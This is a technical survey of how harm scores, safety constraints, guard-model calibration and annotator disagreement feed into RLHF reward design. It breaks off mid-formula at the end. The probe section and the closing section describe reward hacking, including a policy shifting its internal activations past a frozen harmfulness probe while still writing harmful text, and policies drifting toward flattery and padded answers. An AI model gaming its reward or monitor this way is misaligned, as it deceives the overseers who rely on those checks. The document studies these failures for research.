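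The log-odds penalty has no lower limit. Reducing p from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the reward about as much as reducing it from 0.5 to 0.01, so training keeps favouring lower scores even among responses that already look safe. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, a log-odds penalty with weight β multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by (1 − p)/p. A response at 0.0001 therefore gains a factor of about 100 over one at 0.01, although few guard models can measure that difference reliably. A reward of β ln(1 − p) has a much milder effect. It multiplies each probability by 1 − p, which gives the reference model's distribution conditional on the response being harmless.

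### The cost model and constraint in Safe RLHF

The best-known constraint method, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), separates two judgements that ordinary RLHF combines. Annotators labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses to each prompt once for helpfulness and again for harmlessness. A detailed answer to a question about becoming a serial killer ranks first for helpfulness and last for harmlessness.

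The helpfulness rankings went into an ordinary reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels went into a cost model C, which should give higher scores to more harmful responses. For a pair in which response A is the more harmful, with labels s equal to +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, the cost model's loss is

−ln σ(C(A) − C(B)) − ln σ(s_A · C(A)) − ln σ(s_B · C(B)).

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry fit, which leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary. The other two terms set the zero point by treating each label as a comparison with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. With these two terms alone, σ(C) would estimate the probability that an annotator labels the response harmful, and C would be the log-odds of that label.

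The ranking term adds information about which of two harmful responses is worse, but not how much worse. If 95% of annotators find A slightly more harmful than B, the best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores is 2.9. The gap is also 2.9 if A is catastrophic and 95% of annotators notice.

Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most 0. Dai and colleagues judged this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they replaced it with a condition on the average:

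maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where d sets how strict the limit is. To solve this, they trained the policy on R − λC and adjusted the multiplier λ along the way. Each round of the loop updates the policy with the current λ, estimates the average cost, and then raises λ if the average is above the limit or lowers it if the average is below.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also read images, gives an explicit rule for the adjustment:

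ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · J,

where α is a learning rate and J is the amount by which a moving average of the cost exceeds the limit. With λ = 1 and α = 0.1, an excess of 2 raises λ to 1.22, and an average 2 below the limit lowers it to 0.82. The method also divides the training losses by 1 + λ, which stops the updates from growing as λ rises.

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-tuned model. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. This drop reflects the whole pipeline, including fresh annotation in every round and new adversarial prompts from the second round on, and not just the constraint.

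In one smaller comparison, the researchers tried seven fixed values of the penalty weight between 0.01 and 100. Training with weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, sacrificed one goal for the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved the model less than the adjustable multiplier did, as judged by GPT-4. In another comparison, they replaced the cost model with the logits of a plain safety classifier, which was much less efficient at making the policy harmless. This suggests that the rankings contain useful information that the probability of a "harmful" label lacks.

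Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) prove in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* that the constrained problem has the same optimal value as the penalised problem with the right λ, so in theory a constraint has no advantage over a well-chosen fixed penalty. The multiplier adds a way to find the right λ during training, and seven trial values may have missed it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

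### What a limit on the average permits

Results from Liu and colleagues also illustrate how an average can hide harmful responses. They measured costs on five responses to each of 2,000 prompts. Their preferred policy had an average cost of −0.58, which meets a limit of 0, but the standard deviation was 16.70. If the costs were normally distributed, about 49% of the responses would be on the harmful side of zero. A policy with a heavier penalty averaged −9.47 with a standard deviation of 12.41, which under the same assumption puts 22% on the harmful side. They preferred the first policy because it earned a higher reward within the limit.

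Averaging log-odds also lets a very safe-looking response offset a harmful one. Suppose that half of a policy's responses have a harm probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.001. Their log-odds are +4.6 and −6.9, so the average is about −1.2 and the policy passes. Yet its average harm probability is 0.50, which exceeds any sensible limit. A developer who wants to limit the share of harmful responses should therefore constrain the average harm probability.

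Later methods changed the constraint itself. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several, including RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO, which turns the constrained problem into supervised learning.

### What a score of 0.5 can mean

A guard model may score a response at 0.5 for several reasons. The response may be mildly harmful, if developers trained the guard on graded ratings where 0.5 is the middle of the scale. Everyone may agree on that rating. The response may also be a borderline case under the rule, like the joke about a religion that divides annotators. Or the guard may be unable to interpret the response, like the message in regional slang. Borderline cases are common. In a study by Dai and colleagues, crowdworkers agreed with each other on only 66.53% of safety judgements.

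All four forms of the signal treat these cases the same way because each depends only on the score. A threshold at 0.5 applies the full penalty to all of them, and a proportional penalty applies half. Their log-odds are zero, so they add nothing to the average cost in a constraint with a limit of 0.

Mild harm deserves a small penalty no matter how certain the classifier is. For the slang message, half the penalty is only a stopgap until someone supplies labels. As the penalty trains the policy to stop writing such messages, fewer of them reach the annotators, so the classifier can still be uncertain about them after training ends.

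For some guard models, "probability of harm" means how often the policy would produce something unsafe. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) scores partial responses this way. It takes the first 5 to 20 tokens of a response, has the policy finish it 16 times, and defines the risk as the share of completions that a judge model labels unsafe. It then trains a guard to predict this share from the policy's token probabilities. A score of 0.5 means that the policy would write something unsafe from this opening about half the time, even if each completion is clearly safe or clearly unsafe.

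This definition suits a guard meant to stop harmful responses early. After the first ten tokens, the guard kept the success rate of six types of jailbreak attack to 1% or less. Its average calibration error was 71.9% lower than that of the best alternative, although most of the alternatives were built to judge text rather than forecast completions. If the score is used as a training signal, it becomes outdated when an update changes how the policy continues an opening, because the true risk of that opening changes too.

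### How well guard models are calibrated

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts predictions into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. A score of 0.10 means confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points on average.

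*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested how models flag about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks. Half of the items were harmful. Four dedicated guard models had an average calibration error of 0.13 on benchmarks they had not trained on, compared with 0.205 for six general-purpose language models. The guards also raised fewer false alarms. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, in part because its policy covers only four types of harm.

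Missed harms are the more serious weakness for training. A policy trained against a guard receives no penalty for the kinds of harm the guard misses, so any reward for helpfulness pulls the policy towards them. Calibration error doesn't show how much harm a guard misses. Among the five general-purpose models Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error, at 0.127, but missed 54% of harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B instead flagged 85% of harmless items. Subtracting its score from the reward would penalise nearly every response, and much of the penalty would cancel out between responses to the same prompt.

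All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by a constant T fitted on held-out items. The best T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At T = 9, log-odds of 6 shrink to 0.67, and the harm probability falls from 0.998 to 0.66. The correction reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decision or the ranking of items by confidence.

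A guard's probabilities also depend on how common harm is in the data. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) make their assumption about this rate explicit in *Safety Reconstructed*. Their guard model, LLaDA-Guard, hides parts of a text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, and σ(score) is a probability of harm only if safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If 2% of a batch is harmful, a σ(score) of 0.9 that is correct for a balanced dataset means the probability of harm is only 16%. The correction adds a constant to the log-odds, ln(0.02/0.98), or about −3.9.

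The two kinds of error affect the four signals differently, as the rules about shifting and rescaling a reward imply.

| Signal | Log-odds too large by a constant factor | Log-odds wrong by a constant amount |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.5 | No effect | Moves the cut-off |
| Proportional penalty | Changes the gaps between responses | Changes the gaps between responses |
| Log-odds penalty | Same as a heavier penalty | No effect on the optimal policy |
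| Average log-odds of at most 0 | No effect once λ has adjusted | Moves the limit |

A developer can therefore ignore the base rate of harm when using a log-odds penalty, but not when using a constraint. The table covers only errors that are uniform across responses. If a guard is overconfident about one topic but accurate on another, the error affects all four signals.

LLaDA-Guard had an average calibration error of 0.0875 on held-out benchmarks, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, a conventional guard that predicts a verdict directly. Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones, so better calibration doesn't guarantee a better training signal when that signal depends mostly on ranking. Lek and colleagues also revealed prompts to the guards a tenth at a time. The conventional guards' scores often jumped from near 0 to near 1 when a phrase such as "credit card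 details" appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's score rose more gradually. A policy trained against scores that jump like this can earn a large reward by avoiding a phrase.

Scores can also be too extreme to train on. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares ResponseGuard, which outputs a probability in one step, with a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. For the reasoning guard, 99.8% of scores were at zero or one. When Na allowed only 1% false alarms, the reasoning guard caught about a tenth as much harmful content as it did at its normal setting. ResponseGuard had a calibration error of 0.043, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.015.

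Because nearly all scores are at zero or one, a proportional penalty works like a threshold, and it cancels out whenever all responses to a prompt get the same verdict. A log-odds penalty would magnify tiny differences between scores, such as 0.9999 and 0.999999. Sampling the guard's reasoning several times and averaging the verdicts would help little, since Na found that resampling changed only 2.5% of verdicts on text.

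### Probability, severity and whether anyone acts on it

Even if p is perfectly calibrated, the damage that a response does also depends on how likely someone is to carry out the threat and how bad the result would be:

expected harm = p × probability that someone carries out the threat × severity.

Suppose a response about sabotaging a power station has p = 0.99, a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone carries it out, and a severity of 1,000, so its expected harm is about 0.1. A convincing scam message might have p = 0.6, a 20% chance of use and a severity of 5, so its expected harm is 0.6. A penalty on the probability of harm would be larger for the sabotage response, even though a penalty on expected harm would be about six times larger for the scam message.

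*Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance in current models' refusals. The models refused more strongly when a threat was hard to carry out and therefore unlikely, but remained vulnerable to requests for threats that were easy to carry out and likely.

Expected harm isn't necessarily a better training target. The ranking in the example depends on guesses, and if the sabotage had a severity of 100,000, its expected harm would be 9.9 and the order would reverse. Annotators can also judge whether a response breaks a rule far more easily than they can estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance. Finally, a policy trained on probability times severity would exploit whichever of the two the scorer estimates less accurately.

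Coarse grades are a common compromise. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) had a reasoning model grade responses on four levels that combine severity with likelihood. Moderate harm counts as "low" if it is unlikely and "moderate" if its likelihood is not trivial. The top level includes any response with a high worst-case severity, whatever its likelihood, so the scale gives rare disasters more weight than expected harm would. However, a response with a terrible but extremely unlikely outcome also fits the definition of "negligible", which makes its grade ambiguous. The study used the scale to evaluate trained models. A developer who used it as a reward would first have to decide how to grade such responses, since they would come up repeatedly in training.

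### Training against a probe inside the model

A guard model estimates harm from text. Developers can also estimate it from the policy's internal activations with a linear probe, a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the activations with a fixed boundary. A probe takes almost no compute to run, but training can lower its score by changing the policy's activations without changing the text, which would not work against a guard model.

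*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* shows that this happens. The researchers started with instruction-tuned models that had never learned to refuse, or whose refusal mechanism they had removed by deleting one direction from the activations. They fine-tuned these models to lower a probe's harm score, with a KL penalty to preserve other abilities. They kept the probe frozen in one condition, and updated it or trained it from scratch at every step in the others.

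With the frozen probe, the models remained useful but still produced largely harmful text. This was reward hacking inside the network, because training had moved their activations across the probe's fixed boundary while leaving harmful and harmless content just as distinguishable to a new probe.

Retraining the probe removed this escape, because a new probe sets its boundary according to where the harmful activations have moved. Harmful compliance then fell substantially, both for direct requests and under an automated jailbreak attack, while the models became slightly less useful. They rarely refused outright, and instead reinterpreted harmful requests as innocent ones or drifted to unrelated harmless topics. After training, a new probe could still separate harmful from harmless activations at every layer, so developers could keep using probes for monitoring.

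A frozen probe can fail even when no one trains against it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 models after fine-tuning on harmless data. In models whose refusals had weakened, a frozen probe on the last token of the user's request separated harmful from harmless requests as well as it had before fine-tuning. At the last token of the chat template, just before the response, the median frozen probe kept only 38% of its original separation, while a refitted one kept 67%.

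The difference between positions fits an earlier result. According to *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pushing a model's activations along a "harmfulness" direction makes it interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along a "refusal" direction makes it refuse without changing its judgment of whether the instructions are harmful. A probe that has partly learned the refusal direction measures whether the model is about to refuse, so using it to penalize harm could discourage refusals.

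### An upper confidence bound on average cost

Safe RLHF checks its constraint with an estimate of the average cost, and the estimate may be too low by chance. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test for this. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts before training. After training, it measures the policy's cost on n responses to those prompts and computes

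upper bound = average cost + t · s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t comes from Student's t-distribution (about 1.65 for 95% confidence and a large n). The method returns the policy only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, it reports that it has found no solution, and the developer can keep the old model.

Suppose that the average cost is −0.10, the standard deviation is 1 and the limit is 0. With 400 samples, the bound is −0.10 + 1.65/20, or about −0.02, and the policy passes. With 100 samples, it is −0.10 + 1.66/10, or about +0.07, and the policy fails. The two tests differ only in the precision of the average. The spread of harm among the policy's responses is the same in both, and if the costs are normally distributed, 46% of them are above zero.

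The s in this formula measures how much cost varies between responses, and dividing it by √n turns it into uncertainty about the average. HC-RLHF blurs the two during training. To make a pass more likely, it trains the policy under a stricter constraint, average cost + K · s ≤ limit, where K depends on the confidence level and the sample sizes. The policy can satisfy this by lowering its average cost or by making its costs more uniform. In the update that Chittepu and colleagues derive, the penalty on a response with cost c is, apart from a constant,

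λ · [c + K · (c − c̄)²/(2s)],

where c̄ is the average cost. The squared term penalises unusually safe responses as much as unusually harmful ones. At K = 0.5, the total penalty is lowest for a response two standard deviations below the average, and it rises again for responses that are safer still. A confidence bound for testing has thus become a preference for uniformity in training.

GPT-4 compared responses from HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF on 100 prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's response more harmless in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%, and more helpful in 55% and less helpful in 30%. To check the guarantee, the researchers ran 30 trials in which the method was allowed to return an unsafe policy at most 10% of the time, and it never returned one. Thirty successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the trials did not show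 whether the test would reject an unsafe policy.

The guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and it covers only the cost model's scores. Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model on rankings alone, whereas Dai and colleagues also used safety labels. Training on rankings alone does not tie a cost of 0 to the boundary between safe and unsafe, so a policy can be within the limit with high confidence even if the limit is in the wrong place.

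Safety labels would not make the bound account for the cost model's errors either. If the model in the example underestimates cost by 0.2 on average, the true average is +0.10, and the policy that passed with 400 samples is over the limit. Testing it on 10,000 samples would lower the bound to −0.08 and make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

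## Disagreement between annotators and ignorance in the reward model

A reward model's score for a response can be misleading because the model has seen too few similar examples, or because the people who labelled the examples disagreed. Ordinary preference training produces a single score that doesn't distinguish between these causes, so a developer who wants to treat them differently needs extra data.

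### How votes become margins

Suppose ten annotators compare two responses to a prompt, A and B, and seven prefer A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting scores satisfy σ(R(A) − R(B)) = 0.7, so the margin is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Training on the ten votes one by one gives the same result as training once on a soft label of 0.7.

Many developers keep only the majority's choice, a hard label under which A wins with probability 1. The loss is then −ln σ(margin), which falls from 0.36 at a margin of 0.85 to 0.007 at a margin of 5 but never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps increasing the margin until the developer stops training or a regularisation term limits the margin.

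Annotators often disagree about which response is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people judged each pair of responses. With slight preferences excluded, annotators favoured different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings, which run from 1 to 5, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 apart when annotators agreed on the better one. The average gap was still 1.22 when they disagreed, and 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses.

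Training on every vote should shrink the margins of divided pairs, but in these experiments it didn't shrink them more than the margins of other pairs. When a small margin was used as a sign of disagreement, it picked out divided pairs slightly worse than guessing. The AUC was between 0.40 and 0.49 for all the single-score models, including those trained on every vote.

### What a margin leaves out

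A margin fitted to votes reflects how many people preferred a response, not how much better they thought it was, as with the harmlessness rankings in Safe RLHF. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every judgement is equally noisy, so under the model a larger majority must mean a larger difference in quality.

This matters most when annotators belong to groups with different needs. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are American aid for low-income students. Suppose the information makes answers 1 unit less useful to 80% of users and 10 units more useful to the other 20%. Including it adds 1.2 units of usefulness on average, but it loses the vote 80 to 20, so its margin is −1.39 and training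 removes it.

The researchers call anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". They prove that when hidden context is present, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the share of comparisons a response wins, averaged over all the alternatives. Under this voting rule, annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the hidden variation has the same distribution for every response, the Borda ranking usually matches the ranking by average usefulness. In general, however, no method can recover the ranking by average usefulness from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

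Hidden context can come from the question annotators are asked, as well as from differences between annotators. In one Anthropic dataset, annotators judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on the combined data isn't told which criterion applied to each pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested models trained on each half and on both, using pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful response in 52.4% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%.

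To detect hidden context, they trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. They then calculated the share of the total variance that comes from differences between the responses' mean scores:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within responses).

With normal distributions, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The variance within responses represents disagreement between judgements, and the researchers stress that it does not measure a lack of data.

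### Why votes cannot fix both a mean and a spread

Predicting a distribution raises a new difficulty. Suppose that people's ratings of a response follow a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. If ratings of A and B vary independently, then

P(A beats B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A gap of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 1 gives 84%, and so does a gap of 3 with a combined standard deviation of 3. The votes are identical, but the rewards are not. With β = 1, the smaller gap multiplies A's odds against B by 2.7 and the larger one by 20.

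Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) state the problem as a proposition in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same constant leaves every predicted vote unchanged. One constant for the whole dataset would do little harm, since it has the same effect as changing β. But annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the constant can differ between prompts. When a prompt has only one pair of responses, a single vote share cannot determine their two means and two standard deviations.

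Their remedy is to add ratings of single responses against two fixed thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, such as "acceptable" and "excellent". If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that a response reaches each threshold, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding values of Φ⁻¹(q), then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁.

Suppose the threshold is 0 for acceptable and 2 for excellent. If 84% of people call a response at least acceptable and 16% call it excellent, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, so its scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 63% and 37%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 3. One threshold would not be enough to find both values, because a 63% share could come from a low mean with a small spread or a high mean with a large one.

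In their experiments on real data, Fang and colleagues took one score per response from an existing reward model or an AI judge instead of asking people for these ratings, and set the thresholds at quantiles of those scores. The proof assumes that the ratings come from the same distribution of opinions as the votes. A single judge's scores don't contain that distribution, so the learned spread may partly measure how hard it is to predict the judge.

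The results are good but hard to attribute. Llama-3.2-3B, trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset with thresholds from the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached 83.8% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 79.4% for a Bradley–Terry model. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, it reached 61.4%, compared with 60.9%. With MultiPref as the training data, the method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% to 80.4% but lowered it on PPE-P from 59.3% to 58.2%. The gains are hard to attribute because the extra ratings add information from the judge as well as separating mean from spread, and no Bradley–Terry model was given the same information for comparison. A normal-distribution model without the thresholds did about as well as Bradley–Terry, and its means and spreads were strongly correlated, as expected if votes alone cannot separate them.

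### Making soft labels

The most direct soft label is the share of annotators who chose a response, but with few annotators the share itself is uncertain. Three votes out of four and 75 out of 100 both give 0.75. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou, 2025) replaces the share with a distribution over possible shares, which also accounts for how confident and how reliable each annotator is. If every annotator is reliable but only half sure, its formula turns three votes out of four into a label of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and 75 out of 100 into 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The mean describes disagreement, and the standard deviation describes ignorance of its extent. However, if reliable annotators report complete certainty, the formula gives a standard deviation of zero even when only four of them voted.

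AI judges are a cheaper source of soft labels. *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early method for training a harmless assistant without human labels for harm, gave a language model two responses and one of 16 written principles, and asked which response was less harmful. It used the probabilities the model assigned to "(A)" and "(B)", scaled to add up to 1, as the label. These soft labels worked much better than hard ones, probably because they were fairly well calibrated.

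This advantage disappeared when the judge reasoned in writing first. The judge usually committed to one answer in its reasoning, and the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1. The researchers clamped them to between 20% and 80%, which helped slightly, and then to between 40% and 60%, which helped more. Without clamping, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses. A label of 0.999 corresponds to a margin of 6.9, one of 0.8 to 1.39, and one of 0.6 to only 0.41. If nearly all the raw probabilities are extreme, clamping to the narrower range turns nearly all of them into 0.4 or 0.6. The labels still show which response the judge chose, but the developer has set the margin, and 60% is not an estimate of how often the judge is right.

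An AI judge's probability also isn't a forecast of how people would vote. Zhang and colleagues found that a widely used judging prompt produced a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. A developer who replaces annotators with such a judge may lose information about disagreement without noticing.

### Using soft labels in training

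A soft label can set the margin at which training stops, or it can set how much weight a pair gets. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* compares the two in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Writing p for the label and m for the policy's implied margin, *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives these losses:

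- Linear interpolation: −p ln σ(m) − (1 − p) ln σ(−m)
- Geometric averaging: −ln σ((2p − 1) · m)

At p = 0.7 and a margin of zero, interpolation and geometric averaging both push the margin up with a gradient of 0.2, compared with 0.5 for a hard label. Under interpolation, the gradient falls to zero at a margin of 0.85, while under geometric averaging it is still 0.17 there and never reaches zero. At p = 0.5, interpolation pulls the margin towards zero, while geometric averaging gives no gradient at any margin. Interpolation therefore trains the model to predict 0.7, whereas geometric averaging treats 0.7 as weak evidence that A is better.

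In the experiments, a large language model, PaLM 2-L, both supplied the labels and judged the results. On a task of planning everyday activities, policies trained with geometric averaging beat PaLM 2-L's own plans in 85.5% of cases, compared with 83.2% for hard labels and 76.0% for interpolation. The figures against GPT-4's plans were 72.4%, 66.2% and 35.7%. Yet interpolation was the best of the three at predicting preferences between pairs of plans, including pairs from models that were not in the training data. A method can therefore be better at estimating how opinions are divided but worse at producing the response most judges prefer. The evaluation counted wins according to one judge, so serving a minority could not improve a policy's score.

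### Can a reward model tell disagreement from ignorance?

A reward model that also estimates the uncertainty due to its limited training data can give a range for the predicted vote. *RewardUQ* builds such a range from an interval around each score. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, each give or take 0.5, the margin lies between 0 and 2, and the predicted share for A lies between 50% and 88%, with a central estimate of 73%. More labels should narrow the range, but the central estimate may stay at 73% because people are divided.

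Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, estimate both annotator disagreement and the reward model's ignorance. Their model's output layer predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. The variance is meant to represent differences between people. To estimate ignorance, they train three copies of the model with different random seeds and take the largest gap between any two copies' scores.

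Lou and colleagues tested the model on unfamiliar material using arithmetic problems, on which language models were weak. The copies disagreed more, as intended, but the predicted variance also rose sharply. The result of a calculation isn't a matter of taste, so the head must have been responding to ignorance as well. The head learns a larger variance wherever its predictions miss the labels, whether because people differ or because the model doesn't understand the response. The training data, HelpSteer2, gave it little help in telling these causes apart, since Zhang and colleagues note that the public version leaves out the samples with high disagreement.

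Mixing disagreement with ignorance does no harm for some purposes. When Lou and colleagues generated new preference pairs with the policy and kept only the half with the lowest uncertainty, training improved the policy, while training on all the pairs made it worse. An unreliable score is a reason to drop a pair, whatever made the score unreliable. But if the variance did track disagreement, the same filter would remove contested subjects from the data and leave the policy without guidance on them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) runs a similar risk by combining annotators' variance and ensemble variance into one confidence-adjusted score. It assumes that both indicate a mistaken reward, which may not be true when it is well known who supports a response and who opposes it.

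Mukherjee and colleagues found that labels recording annotators' disagreement help a model separate that disagreement from its own ignorance. Without such labels, their model could still learn a variance from its prediction errors, much as Lou and colleagues' head does, but the correlation between that variance and annotators' disagreement fell from 0.785 to 0.523. The model's separate estimate of its own ignorance hardly changed.

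The clearest test comes from outside language models. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) trained five classifiers on photographs of faces, each labelled by ten people, and applied the entropy decomposition to their predictions. The aleatoric part had a rank correlation of 0.657 with human disagreement, but the epistemic part, which should have been largely unrelated, reached 0.586. A classifier trained on the distribution of votes did slightly better than the aleatoric part, at 0.671.

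Even this imperfect separation was useful. The researchers rejected images with high epistemic uncertainty and kept ambiguous but familiar faces, reporting the ambiguity. When both methods rejected unfamiliar images at the same rate, this approach kept about 1.8 times as many ambiguous faces as a single uncertainty score did. A developer could test a reward model in the same way, by checking the variance against held-out votes and the ensemble's disagreement against deliberately unfamiliar responses. Each estimate should also respond only weakly to the other's test, a condition that Lou and colleagues' variance did not meet.

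### Noise, evidence or authority

How to label a pair that annotators disagree on depends on what their votes are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about some fact (such as whether a statement is true or what a community thinks), or have authority to decide how the system should behave.

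These roles give different labels for the same seven votes out of ten:

| What the votes are | Label for A | Suitable annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to apply the designers' judgement | 1, unless the designers disagree | People who judge as the designers would |
| Independent reports of a fact, each right 70% of the time | 0.97 | People with relevant expertise |
| A sample of a community's views | 0.70, with a standard error of 0.14 | A representative sample |
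| A decision by majority rule | 1 | A representative sample whose decisions the developer accepts |

The 0.97 comes from Bayes' rule. If A and B start out equally likely to be correct, a four-vote lead for A multiplies its odds by (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30. A larger panel that split 70 to 30 would leave almost no doubt about the fact, but the share of the community in favour would still be about 0.70. The calculation assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, so it overstates the evidence if they share a misconception.

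The data give little support for treating all disagreement between annotators as noise. In a sample of divided pairs, Zhang and colleagues found that different preferences about length contributed to 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Ambiguous prompts contributed to about a fifth in each dataset. Errors in the responses, which some annotators missed or judged less serious, contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. A majority label can be correct when annotators disagree about an error, but it can still misrepresent a disagreement about length.

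Coyne therefore recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the annotators' role in each. For example, experts could settle whether a medical claim is accurate, while a representative panel decides how freely the assistant should discuss religion. The choice also affects quality control. Agreement between annotators is a sensible check when they report facts, but discarding those who often disagree would bias a panel meant to represent the public.

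Authority is the hardest role to turn into a label. Majority rule is a common default, and people can accept losing one vote more easily if they expect to win others. The Pell Grant example shows the weakness of majority rule when the same minority keeps losing on matters important to it. Coyne suggests that weighting votes by group may then be appropriate, but that requires a moral argument that can't be derived from the votes.

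Even when the label records the minority's share of the vote, the policy may almost never give the response the minority preferred. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give A or B, and the reward model has learned the margin of 0.85 exactly. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives A 70% of the time, matching the vote. With β = 0.1, it gives A 99.98% of the time, almost as if the label had been 1.

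## Penalising rewards that the reward model is unsure of

A policy trained against a reward model drifts towards responses that the reward model has overrated. Hahami and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Gao and colleagues compared the reward model used in training with a stronger one that stood in for human judgement. The two models' scores diverged as training went on. This kind of reward hacking often produces flattery and padded answers.

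Developers can catch some of these errors by using several reward models. If the models err independently, a response that one of them overrates by chance usually gets an ordinary score from the others. In the earlier example of 100 equally good responses, averaging the scores of ten such models reduces the overrating of the top response from 2.5 points to about 0.8. Developers can also lower the reward wherever the models disagree, an approach researchers call pessimism.

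### Rules for combining an ensemble

Hahami and colleagues attribute three rules for turning an ensemble's scores into one reward to a 2024 paper by Coste and colleagues:

- Mean aggregation takes the average score.
- Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score.
- Uncertainty-weighted optimisation takes the mean minus λ times the variance, where the developer chooses λ.

Suppose ten reward models score two answers to a prompt. Eight score a lively answer 2, and two score it −4, perhaps because they detect a factual error. The lively answer's mean score is 0.8, and the sample variance is 6.4. All ten score a dull answer 0.5. The table shows the lively answer's reward under each rule, and how often the optimal policy gives that answer if β = 1 and the reference model is equally likely to give either one.

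| Rule | Reward of the lively answer | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8 | 57% |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 0.16 | 42% |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | −2.4 | 5% |
| Minimum | −4 | 1% |

The dull answer scores higher than the lively one once λ exceeds 0.05. Penalties above that level prevent a mistake if the two dissenting models are right, but rule out the better answer if they are wrong.

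### One formula behind the rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from a single formula. They start with the distribution p of rewards that the ensemble gives a response, which for the lively answer is 80% at 2 and 20% at −4. An imaginary adversary may replace p with another distribution Q to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays β for each nat of KL divergence between Q and p:

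penalised reward = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward by exp(−r/β) and rescales:

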